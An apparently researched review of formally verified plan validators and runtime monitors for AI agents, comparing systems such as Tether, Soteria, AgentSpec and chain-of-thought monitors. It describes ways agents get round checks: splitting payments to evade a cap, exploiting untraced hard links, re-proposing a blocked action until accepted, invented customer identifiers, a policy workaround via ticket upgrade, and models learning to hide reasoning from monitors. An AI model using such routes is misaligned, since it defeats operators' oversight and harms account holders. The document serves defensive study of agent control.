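Researchers in automated planning have long used plan validators, which check whether a complete plan solves a given planning problem. Each action's preconditions must hold when the action is taken, and the final state must satisfy the goal. A plan to pay Ana 200, 200 and then 150 dollars in one day would fail at the third payment, whichever planner produced it.

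People trust a validator mainly because it should be much simpler than a planner. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that this argument is weaker when actions take time. In their example, a lift door must stay open the whole time a passenger is entering, so the validator must reject a plan that shuts the door partway through, even if it was open when the passenger started. They also consider VAL, the C++ validator that most planning competitions use, hard to inspect for bugs.

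Abdulaziz and Koller therefore wrote a short definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A person supplies the main steps of a proof, and a small kernel checks every inference, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can't produce a false theorem. They then wrote a checking algorithm that splits each action into a start, an end and a series of checks in between, and runs through these in order. They proved that the algorithm accepts every plan that meets the definition and rejects every plan that doesn't.

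They also compared their verified validator with VAL on problems from a 2014 competition. The two gave the same verdict on every plan. The verified validator was slower but never took more than a second. It computes with exact fractions, while VAL needs the user to set a minimum time between actions and can reject valid plans if that time is too long.

The proof doesn't cover the parser, which reads the plan and the problem from a file. If the parser misreads an action, the verified algorithm checks the wrong plan. The trusted base also includes the Isabelle kernel, the software that turns the algorithm into a running program, and the description of the actions, because the proof assumes their listed effects are accurate.

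Some PDDL type declarations can be interpreted in more than one way. The earlier validator by Abdulaziz and Lammich, on which this one builds, chose one interpretation for its formal definition. This removes the ambiguity, but a user who had a different interpretation in mind gets a proof about a rule they didn't intend.

A proof-carrying plan comes with evidence that it matches the problem's specification. In some programming languages, a type can express a logical statement, and any program of that type counts as a proof of the statement (the Curry-Howard correspondence). *Proof-carrying plans* (Schwaab, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2019) uses this correspondence in a prototype written in the language Agda. The planning problem becomes a type, and the plan becomes an executable function. Agda's type checker automatically confirms that the function has the right type and therefore matches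 the specification. The method targets the step from a plan to running code, where an ordinary translation could introduce errors. An operator would still have to trust the type checker and the formulas that describe the problem.

### Tether, a validator for agents that run commands

All of this assumes that someone has listed what each action does. For a coding agent, that is often impossible in advance. The agent types commands into a terminal, and a single command can start a script that reads dozens of files and contacts a server. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, get around this by running each command first and deciding afterwards whether its effects may stand:

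1. Tether runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system, while a local proxy holds back every outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. It translates these calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
4. A monitor checks the abstract actions against the policy. If they all comply, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

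The monitor also keeps a sensitivity label for every file and for the agent's own working memory. A simplified rule from the paper is

*on uploadNet(src, dest): if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public then allow, else deny*

Here src is the file, dest is the server, σ[src, content] is the label on the file's content, and ⊑ means "no more sensitive than". Suppose the agent uploads a public status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then uploads that file again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the two commands are identical, because copying the inventory also copied its label.

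The monitor and its policies are programs in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Sistla and colleagues proved that, for every policy in their language, adding a permissive rule never cancels a prohibition, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a blocked action leaves the labels unchanged. These properties help rule writers avoid some common mistakes, but they don't show that a policy is good, since bad policies have them too.

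They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested. One is that secret data is never sent to an outside server. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover every starting state and every finite sequence of abstract actions that the policy allows, so they hold for any planner, including a hostile one that knows the policy. A language model helped write the proofs, which is safe because Lean's kernel checks them, much as a validator checks an untrusted planner's proposals.

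### The step the proofs leave out

Tether's theorems apply to abstract actions, while the agent's commands produce system calls. Sistla and colleagues call the mapping between them the semantic contract, and their guarantee holds only if it is correct. If the tracing software misses one way of copying a file, the copy keeps a harmless label and the verified monitor lets it out. The trusted base also includes the operating system's kernel, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, and Lean's own kernel, compiler and runtime.

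To reduce the risk, the mapping makes conservative assumptions. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them, even if the script wrote something unrelated. A search through all folders therefore counts as reading every secret file in them, and later actions may be blocked unnecessarily.

Sistla and colleagues could test the mapping but not prove it correct. They generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, then carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, such as a pipeline of commands or a direct transfer inside the kernel. Tether had to reach the same labels and decision. They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, attack the system on ten tasks. Against the first version, 40 percent of attacks succeeded, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of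 repairs, none succeeded. This is encouraging, but only for the attacks this one model tried. The earlier failures also show that the verified monitor had been relying on a faulty mapping.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that fell within its scope. That scope covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, so it leaves out background processes and database queries. Tether can block these outright, but it can't yet tell harmful ones from harmless ones. It also interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 percent. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2 percent of runs on one benchmark and 22.1 percent on the other are beyond any formal monitor, because assessing them requires understanding what the content means. For example, an agent that writes malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about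 files.

On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and interrupted 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. When given Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2 percent of the attacks and interrupted 3.5 percent of the harmless runs, fewer than Tether did. But the judge's errors differed from Tether's. It sometimes allowed requests to servers that the policy didn't permit, and it couldn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts.

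The test also favoured Tether because Sistla and colleagues had developed the policy by repeatedly trying it on benchmark runs and revising the rules, with a language model proposing the changes. The policy may therefore block more harmless work on tasks that were not used to develop it.

AWS reports that it too used Lean, building a formal model of the Cedar language and proving key safety and security properties of its components. According to Sistla and colleagues, Cedar pairs its Lean specification with a separate, faster program and tests whether the two give the same answers. The evidence that the proved properties hold for the program in use therefore comes from testing.

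### From ordinary language to formal rules

Most operators will state their rules in ordinary language and need help formalizing them. Dantas and colleagues call this step the field's bottleneck. They report that only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language-model translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

Those numbers are separate scores for two models in *Planetarium*. GPT-4o, given only instructions, scored 24.8 percent. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that Zuo and colleagues trained further on this task, scored 34.2 percent, the best result in the study.

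Zuo and colleagues built a collection of 145,918 planning problems, each with an English description and a correct PDDL version. The problems came from three standard puzzles: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o received the description and the PDDL file that defines the puzzle's actions, and had to write the starting state and the goal. Its answers were well-formed PDDL 96.1 percent of the time and described a problem that a planner could solve 94.4 percent of the time, but most described the wrong problem. Earlier studies had checked only whether a planner could find a solution, which would have missed most of these errors.

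One goal has many correct descriptions, so Zuo and colleagues couldn't judge an answer by comparing texts alone. If there are only two blocks, "block 1 is on block 2" means the same as "block 1 is on block 2, and block 2 is on the table". Their program adds every fact that the goal implies, turns both versions into graphs of objects and facts, and tests whether the graphs match.

The study is strong evidence that a formal text can look right and mean something else, but it is weak evidence about safety rules because the models never wrote preconditions, where a payment cap would go. The file with the actions already contained them. Some of the errors were about conventions. Models kept declaring types for objects in puzzles that don't use types, and scores rose considerably when the checker ignored this. On the other hand, the descriptions followed templates, and real requests are messier.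 Several generations of models have appeared since 2024. A current model translating a payment rule could do much better than 34 percent, but the study can't show by how much.

Dantas and colleagues found a similar pattern for temporal logic. Leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas often don't express the intended meaning. No study in the review achieved a semantic error rate below 10 percent for open-ended tasks. The newer results don't all measure the same thing. In work by Ramani and colleagues, for instance, GPT-5 classified whether plans followed their specifications with an F1 score of 96.3 percent (F1 combines misses and false alarms). Dantas and colleagues note that nobody had verified the meaning of the formal models GPT-5 generated in the process.

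### Checking a translation

Dantas and colleagues describe NL2Spec, which asks the user to clarify ambiguous requirements, and ClarifySTL, which does the same for rules about continuous signals such as speed. A third method, hierarchical semantic decomposition, splits a complicated requirement into simpler parts before translating it. In their assessment, these methods reduce errors but do not guarantee the right meaning.

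The payment cap of "at most 500 dollars in a day" could refer to a calendar day or to any 24 hours. If it means a calendar day, the assistant may send Ana 500 dollars at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later. A useful question for operators would be whether both payments should go through. Most could answer it at once, though few could find the problem in a formula. Showing people concrete cases is therefore probably a better way to review a rule than showing them the formal version.

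Another remedy is for an operator to have two models translate a rule independently, then compare the translations with an equivalence check like the one in *Planetarium*. A mismatch means that at least one translation is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that both are right, since both models may have made the same mistake, such as assuming calendar days.

Tether's proofs do something similar with two kinds of statement. The 24 rules specify what the monitor does with each action, and the seven properties describe what must never happen as a result. A rule with a gap will usually fail to imply one of the properties, and the search for a proof may turn up a sequence of actions that exploits the gap. People can also review seven short properties more easily than 24 rules with long lists of exceptions. But the proofs can't check a property that nobody thought to write down.

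### A cap that works and fails its purpose

Suppose the operator introduced the payment cap so that a hijacked assistant couldn't empty the account. An attacker who controls ten accounts has the assistant pay 500 dollars to each. Each recipient's total is exactly 500 dollars, so the validator allows all ten transfers, and the operator's account loses 5,000 dollars in one day. The rule doesn't limit the number of recipients, so an attacker with more accounts could take another 500 dollars through each.

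The validator is sound, a proof assistant could confirm that its code is correct, and the formula is a faithful translation of the operator's sentence. But that sentence limits only the amount sent to each recipient, and the operator cared about the total leaving the account.

Several extra rules would help, each at a price:

| Extra rule | Most that can leave in one day | Most that can leave in 30 days | Example of harmless work it blocks |
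|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 dollars per recipient, without limit | No limit | None |
| At most 1,000 dollars a day in total | 1,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars | Three bills of 400 dollars due on the same day |
| Only four approved recipients | 2,000 dollars | 60,000 dollars | The first payment to a new supplier |
| At most 3,000 dollars in any 30 days | 3,000 dollars | 3,000 dollars | The last bills of an expensive month |

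The right choice depends on how much the user can afford to lose and how often they pay new people, neither of which a proof assistant can determine. Formal methods can help once the operator has written the purpose down. If the required property is "no more than 1,000 dollars leave the account in a day", a search for counterexamples soon finds transfers of 500, 500 and 1 dollar to three different people. Ray showed that no tool can answer every question of this kind for a sufficiently powerful rule language, but this counterexample takes only three steps.

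A clever planner can find such gaps without being hostile. If a user asks it to pay a 2,000-dollar invoice and the validator blocks the single payment, the planner might respond by splitting the amount among four accounts that belong to the same supplier.

### Keeping the rules up to date

Writing good rules takes a long time even without AI. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for the Linux operating system. Their own policy uses the same 24 rules for every task, but someone has to choose the sensitivity labels and permitted servers for each task. In their tests, they took these from the task descriptions. After seeing Soteria run, He and colleagues also had to correct its rules and add new ones.

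Tools then change while the rules stay the same. A payment service may rename an argument from "amount" to "amount_cents", after which a limit of 500 allows only five dollars. Users would notice that mistake quickly because the validator would block ordinary payments. The reverse change, from cents to dollars, would multiply the real limit by a hundred, and the validator would still report every transfer as compliant.

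A tool's description isn't a reliable warning of such changes. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a vetting system on 16 tools, eight of which were malicious versions that kept the original descriptions and visible functions. The system gathers facts about each tool and applies rules such as

*deny(Tool) :- capability(Tool, shell_exec), network_access(Tool).*

where ":-" means "if" and the comma means "and". This rule rejects any tool that can both run commands and reach the network. With facts from descriptions, system calls and trial runs, the system classified 88 percent of the tools correctly. When Ravindran and Deochake added an analysis of the source code, it revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules also rejected more harmless tools with broad powers. With only 16 tools, a single extra mistake would change the accuracy by about six points, so the result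 mainly demonstrates that the method can work.

Responsibility for upkeep is hard to assign because the people involved know different things. The tool's maker knows when the tool changes, the operator knows what the rules are for, and a specialist may be the only one who can read the formulas. A cautious operator can have the validator block every new tool, and every new version of an old one, until somebody has reviewed how its calls map onto the rules. This preserves the guarantee but causes false blocks after each update. If the reviewer misclassifies a call, though, the validator will apply a correct rule to the wrong action.

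Rules about low-level effects need less upkeep. Tether's policy can stay the same when an agent installs a new program, because the program still has to read files and contact servers through the operating system. But Tether's rule language compares labels and looks up names in lists, and cannot do arithmetic. Bank transfers of $5 and $5,000 both appear to it as data going to the bank's server. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding counts and rate limits later. A cap in dollars would also require someone to write code that extracts the amount from each request, and to update it whenever the bank changes its format.

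## Experiments that keep the validator and change the planner

Rules take so much work to write and maintain that an operator will want to keep them when a better model comes out. If the rules are safety properties and the new planner acts through the same interface, the guarantee still holds. But the operator can't know in advance how much useful work the new planner will get done under the old rules, or whether the software enforces them. Several experiments from 2026 address both questions, most by running one validator with different planners.

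### Soteria with four planners

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. In 50, an agent manages airline reservations for a simulated customer, and in 114 it handles orders for an online shop. Both sets come from the τ²-bench benchmark. The other 43, from the Toolathlon benchmark, involve files, documents and terminal commands. Four language models each attempted every task once. In the airline and shop tasks, the same model also played the customer, so changing the planner changed the customer too.

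The model first writes a plan as a small program with steps, tool calls and branching conditions. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks every path through the plan for rule violations and dead ends. If the plan fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. The model then starts work, using the plan as a guide. It may depart from the plan, but the monitor checks each tool call before it runs.

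A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, and He and colleagues checked the draft against each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark. They corrected and extended the rule sets during the later audit. The sets are short, with 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule.

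| Planner | Airline, no validator | Airline, Soteria | Shop, no validator | Shop, Soteria | Toolathlon, no validator | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

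With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any task, while success rates ranged from 9.3 to 90.4 percent. Without a validator, the share of tasks free of violations ranged from 41.9 to 90.4 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The perfect score comes from the monitor rather than the verified plans, as He and colleagues showed by adding Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With verified plans but no monitor, 80 percent of tasks were free of violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 58 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100 percent. In the full system, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification, so most of its violations without the monitor presumably happened because the model departed from a good plan.

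The plans did help the models finish their tasks. Without a validator, Claude Opus 4.6 often gathered everything it needed for an exchange or a return and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57 percent of the shop tasks that required one. Giving the model a plan that includes the next step fixes this, but an operator who installed only the monitor wouldn't get this improvement.

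The evidence that Soteria increases task completion is also weaker than the evidence that it ensures compliance. When He and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, they ran each monitor five times and allowed three retries per plan instead of eight. Soteria completed an average of 50.8 percent of tasks and the rival monitor, AgentSpec, completed 48.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the five Soteria runs contained a violation.

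On Toolathlon, the rules lowered the completion rate for two of the models. Counting all completed tasks, including those where the model violated the rules, Opus completed 30.2 percent without a validator and 18.6 percent with Soteria. Haiku's rate fell from 16.3 to 9.3 percent.

### What a perfect score can miss

The rules that He and colleagues used have gaps that the perfect score can't reveal, because it measures compliance with those same rules. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One rule requires the amount to be either $100 or $50 per passenger, and another requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but no rule ties the amount to which of these happened. An agent could therefore give a family of four $400 for a delay instead of $200 and still get a perfect score.

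A run without a validator revealed another gap. A customer asked GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations, and it first upgraded one of them to business class, which made the ticket eligible for cancellation. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. Soteria's rules would have stopped this run because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The rules don't appear to forbid the workaround itself, so an agent that made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade would pass. A new planner may therefore exploit a gap that the old one never used, even if the rules and the monitor stay the same.

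Two of the Toolathlon rules require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. These are liveness properties, which a monitor can't guarantee. Soteria checks for a missing read when it verifies the plan and again at the end of the task, but the model still has to do the reading, so the perfect score on these two rules is a measured rate rather than a guarantee. Even if the 43 tasks were a random sample of such work, a model that never failed on them could have a true failure rate of nearly 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

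### AgentSpec with the same four planners

Wang, Poskitt and Sun built AgentSpec, whose trigger-and-condition rules are simpler than Soteria's. To run AgentSpec with the same models, He and colleagues translated their own rules into its format. The next table shows the percentage of tasks free of violations, first without a validator and then with AgentSpec.

| Planner | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
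|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0 → 84.0 | 86.0 → 85.1 | 41.9 → 93.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.0 → 76.0 | 90.4 → 90.4 | 51.2 → 60.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 → 62.0 | 88.6 → 91.2 | 55.8 → 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 → 86.0 | 87.7 → 88.6 | 55.8 → 46.5 |

A working rule-based monitor stops every violation of the rules it contains, so the remaining violations probably breach requirements that AgentSpec's format can't express or that the translation lost. AgentSpec's developers might have translated the rules better, so the figures may understate what the system can do.

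The Toolathlon column shows that testing with only one planner can mislead. AgentSpec appears to prevent most violations if tested only with GPT-5.4-mini, but none if tested only with Opus. GPT-5.4-mini's figure looks less impressive given that it completed 2.3 percent of these tasks under AgentSpec, compared with 27.9 percent for Opus, because a planner that gets little done has few chances to break a rule.

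### Four small checks, on an old model and a newer one

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tried a much simpler validator on the airline tasks. It consists of four short Python checks that read the reservation database before the agent changes anything. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that violates the policy. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, 78 percent of failures left the database in a wrong state without producing an error message.

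Reddy and colleagues counted a run as a success if the benchmark's own evaluator accepted the final database, so they did not grade the checks against themselves. They chose the four checks using GPT-4o-mini and kept them unchanged for GPT-5.2:

| Planner | Runs in each condition | Success without checks | Success with checks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
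| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The result for GPT-4o-mini held up in the repeat. Reddy and colleagues call the result for GPT-5.2 only suggestive, because they didn't repeat it and its interval almost reaches zero.

The newer model still proposed forbidden changes, though on fewer tasks. The checks blocked at least one call on 26 of the 50 tasks with GPT-4o-mini and on 18 with GPT-5.2. On those 18 tasks, the checks raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 33.3 to 66.7 percent. But it did worse on three of them with the checks than without, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that checks tuned on one model may block too much with another.

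They also looked at whether each check was right. For every blocked call, pooled over several runs, they asked whether the benchmark's reference solution makes the same change:

| What the check asks | Calls blocked | Correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 |
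| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check. The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. Like the cancellation check, it is deterministic, so it will repeat the mistake whenever the same situation comes up.

One task shows why that check works so well. To get a cancellation that the policy forbids, the customer lies about when he made the booking. The check takes the booking time from the database, so it works even if the model believes him, though a better model may be harder to fool. Runs with the checks handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16, and runs without them at most once in 16.

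If one of the validator's checks crashes, the system lets the call through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs wouldn't block harmless work, but it means the guarantee holds only if no check crashes. A new planner that phrases its calls in unusual ways might cause more crashes.

Some of the gain may also have come from the explanation given with each refusal. Reddy and colleagues didn't test a version that refuses without giving a reason, so their results can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the refusal itself. A planner that uses these explanations poorly would benefit less. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

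A validator's effect depends on the tools as well as the planner. The shop's tools already reject most forbidden requests. On eight shop tasks, a similar set of checks lowered the success rate from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, mostly because of a bug in one of the checks.

### A gate for household robots

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, varied both the language model and the way it plans. Their planners control a household robot in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. The validator, about 250 lines of code, tracks where the robot is, what it has found, what it's holding, and what is open or switched on. For example, the robot may pick something up only if it has found an object and its hands are empty. When a planned step breaks such a precondition, the system has the model repair that part of the plan before the robot moves.

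Across 38 tasks and four open-weight models, the gate blocked 206 actions. (The description of the setup lists five models.) Bui and colleagues then measured what share of each plan's steps the simulator accepted, with and without the gate:

- For a planner that writes the whole plan in one go, the share rose by 10.7 percentage points.
- For one that reasons step by step first, it rose by 8.1 points.
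- For one that splits the task into subgoals, it rose by 4.1 points.
- For SAGE's own planner, which already uses the same checks while planning, it rose by 1.6 points.

Only the first gain is statistically significant. The pattern makes sense, since a planner that makes fewer mistakes gives the gate less to correct.

The gate has no access to the simulator's results, so this score, unlike Soteria's, doesn't simply confirm the validator's own rules. But a gate can improve the score without getting the robot any closer to its goal, because removing steps that the simulator would have rejected automatically raises the share of steps accepted.

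The 206 blocked actions are also weaker evidence about safety than they appear. Bui and colleagues call them unsafe, but a typical one is an attempt to take a potato out of a closed fridge. A real robot that tried this could hit the door, but in the simulator it's mostly just a failed action.

A second test, on the VirtualHome benchmark with its own scoring, supports the view that the benefit depends on the planner. Over 305 tasks, adding the validator to SAGE raised the share of executable plans by 3.7 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 3.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 1.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. The validator did not affect whether the plans achieved the right result.

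Weak planners do not always gain the most. In the shop tasks, Opus was the strongest of the four planners and gained the most from Soteria. It already had the information it needed but needed a push to act, which Soteria's plan supplied. How much a planner gains seems to depend on whether its remaining failures are the kind the system corrects.

### When the verifier is the same model as the planner

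An operator can also have a language model judge each call. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier Tax* on 50 airline and 115 shop tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They ran two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, with no verifier, with a verifier that had general instructions, and with one that also had the policy rules. They ran each task three times with every combination of model and setup, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

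At best, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke a rule. Yet the agents' rate of safe success, meaning tasks finished with the right result and no violations, was under 5 percent in most settings and never above 5.3 percent.

The same experiment suggests that blocking does not cripple agents. Safe success was already between 0 and 2.6 percent without any verifier. Overall success, which includes runs with violations, barely changed when a verifier was added. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21.2 percent of the shop tasks with no verifier and 21.5 percent with the policy verifier. The clear drawback was extra computation, since the verifier arrangements used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

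Most of the shop violations came from invented data. GPT-OSS-20B used made-up identifiers in 93.7 percent of its shop episodes. In one case, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

The policy verifier's instructions partly explain why it missed so much. They require it to approve every search for a customer's identity, because an agent has to search before it can verify anyone. Invented names enter through these searches. Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic provenance rule instead, which would reject any identifier that hadn't come up earlier in the session. This rule would work the same way for any planner.

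The experiment provides limited evidence about model-agnostic validators because the same model planned, acted and verified. Replacing GPT-OSS-20B with GLM-4-9B therefore changed both the planner and the verifier, so the experiment never tested one validator with different planners. A model checking its own proposal may also miss the same problems it missed when writing it.

The same is true of the comparisons that He and colleagues ran with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia software that can have a language model judge each call. Having GPT-5.4-mini judge its own calls raised the share of violation-free airline tasks from 64 to 76 percent, while having Opus judge its own calls left the share at 82 percent.

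The other feature is that after three refusals in a row, the system of Sah and colleagues accepted the planner's last proposal so that the episode could continue. This happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and counting those episodes as failures would have lowered success by at most 0.3 points. But it rules out any guarantee, however good the verifier, because a planner could get a forbidden action accepted by proposing it three times in a row.

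### One planner, two judges

Ray's closed-loop experiment works the other way round. The planner, a model of 7 billion parameters, stayed the same, and Ray ran it with no judge and with each of two judges:

| | No judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in 949 episodes | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Calls blocked | none | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

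The fall from 45 to 4 is far too large to be chance, but a validator that blocked 78 percent of calls at random would also stop many attacks. If each attack needed one particular call and the agent never retried, about 10 of the 45 would get through. The strict judge let only 4 through, so it does better than random blocking, but by less than the fall from 45 to 4 suggests.

The fall from 45 to 30 under the lenient judge was not statistically significant across the benchmark's task groups. In Ray's paired reruns of 389 tasks, 29 attacks that had succeeded before failed with the lenient judge in place, and 22 that had failed before succeeded. With the strict judge, 34 attacks changed from success to failure and 5 from failure to success. A simple count of successful attacks can hide these changes in both directions.

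Some of the new attacks may come from the agent's reactions to refusals. If its behaviour also varies from run to run, others will occur by chance.

These results concern one planner, but they matter to operators who replace their planner. An operator can't tell from an unguarded planner's logs how it reacts to refusals, so they have to run each new planner with the validator in place.

### What to measure again after a change of planner

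Enforcement of precise safety rules needs the least new testing when the planner changes, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the planner. A violation with a new planner would point to a bug, a path the validator doesn't cover, or a new tool. The operator should look for these directly, for example by checking that the planner can't act outside the validator, that its calls don't crash any checks, and that no setting lets a planner through if it keeps trying.

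Rates measured with one planner have to be measured again with another. The share of harmless calls that a validator blocks can change even if its code doesn't, because another planner gets into different situations. Task success, the planner's response to refusals, the accuracy of any semantic judge and the cost can also change. For example, an airline task under Soteria cost 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini and 79.6 cents with Opus.

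For these measurements, an operator needs new tasks more than repeated runs. Reddy and colleagues tripled the number of runs with GPT-4o-mini on the same 50 tasks, but the interval around the gain stayed 17 points wide. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the tasks.

The published evidence has the same weakness on a larger scale. He et al., Reddy et al. and Sah et al. all used one family of airline and shop tasks with simulated customers. He et al. revised their rules after seeing results, and Reddy et al. tested their checks on the same tasks they had used to select those checks. None of these studies tested a planner that had trained against the validator or was trying to defeat it. Dantas et al. were similarly cautious about the wider field, giving seven of its nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

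A more convincing experiment would fix the rules in advance, use unfamiliar planners and tasks, and have outsiders compare the results with the written policy. SAGE's test on VirtualHome comes closest, with unchanged code, a different benchmark and independent scoring. But its rules cover undisputed physical constraints, such as having to open the fridge before taking out the potato. Airline and bank rules are easier to get wrong, and the people who formalized them have so far also done most of the scoring.

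## Comparisons with checkers that also read the planner's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act. An assistant that found Ana's planted request in an invoice might write "the invoice asks me to send Ana 200 dollars" and then propose the transfer. A checker that reads this sentence could learn that the request didn't come from the user, which it couldn't learn from the proposal alone.

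Reasoning can also reveal a plan before any part of it looks wrong. If the planner writes that it will split a 2,000-dollar invoice into four payments to get around the cap, a checker that reads this can object before the first payment goes out. Reasoning can also clarify an ambiguous action, such as whether the planner is deleting a log file to free disk space or to hide a mistake.

A model-agnostic validator has none of these advantages. How much that matters depends on what reasoning the planner writes down and whether that reasoning can be trusted.

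### When reasoning can help

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out when reading the reasoning can help at all. They consider a monitor that has to predict whether a model's output has some property Y, such as being code that cheats on its tests. X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. Let δ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

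*0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),*

where I(Y; Z | X), the conditional mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y to someone who already knows the prompt. If it reveals nothing, there is no gain. If I is 0.02 in natural units, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The reasoning also has to be informative about the right thing. An assistant's reasoning might settle exactly how an email will open and contain no clue about whether the attachment is private.

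The theorem compares the reasoning monitor with one that reads only the prompt, whereas a validator also reads the proposal. This matters because Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so reasoning can't improve the verdict of a perfect judge of outputs. The payment cap is an example. Reasoning can still help if the judge of outputs makes mistakes, as a judge of private data does, or if the rule is about motive, which the output may not reveal. It can also help if someone wants a warning before there is any output.

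Real monitors do worse than the best possible one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two sources. The first is an information gap, where the monitor misinterprets how the particular planner's reasoning leads to its outputs. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor would fail to detect a violation even if it were given the output. They expect elicitation errors to cause more of the shortfall with current models, and a more capable monitor can reduce these errors. Closing the information gap requires a monitor that models the particular planner better. The surest way to get one is to use the planner's own model as the monitor, but then the checker is no longer model-agnostic.

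### One monitor with three views

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach the model to hide what it is doing. Guan and colleagues then built a suite of tests to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the suite to Astra, the model it released in September 2026. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads a record of Astra's work and answers a question about it. The questions are of three types:

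- Did a change in the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take to reach a solution?
- Does the output have a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests?

The monitor gets the reasoning alone, the actions and outputs alone, or the full record. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the monitor's score is the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A monitor that is right on 90 percent of positive cases and 90 percent of negative cases scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

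Monitors that could read the reasoning or the full record did much better than those that saw only actions. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the same ordering for two small models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times. On one legal-judgment task, the action-only score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 percent when the number of passes rose from four to eight.

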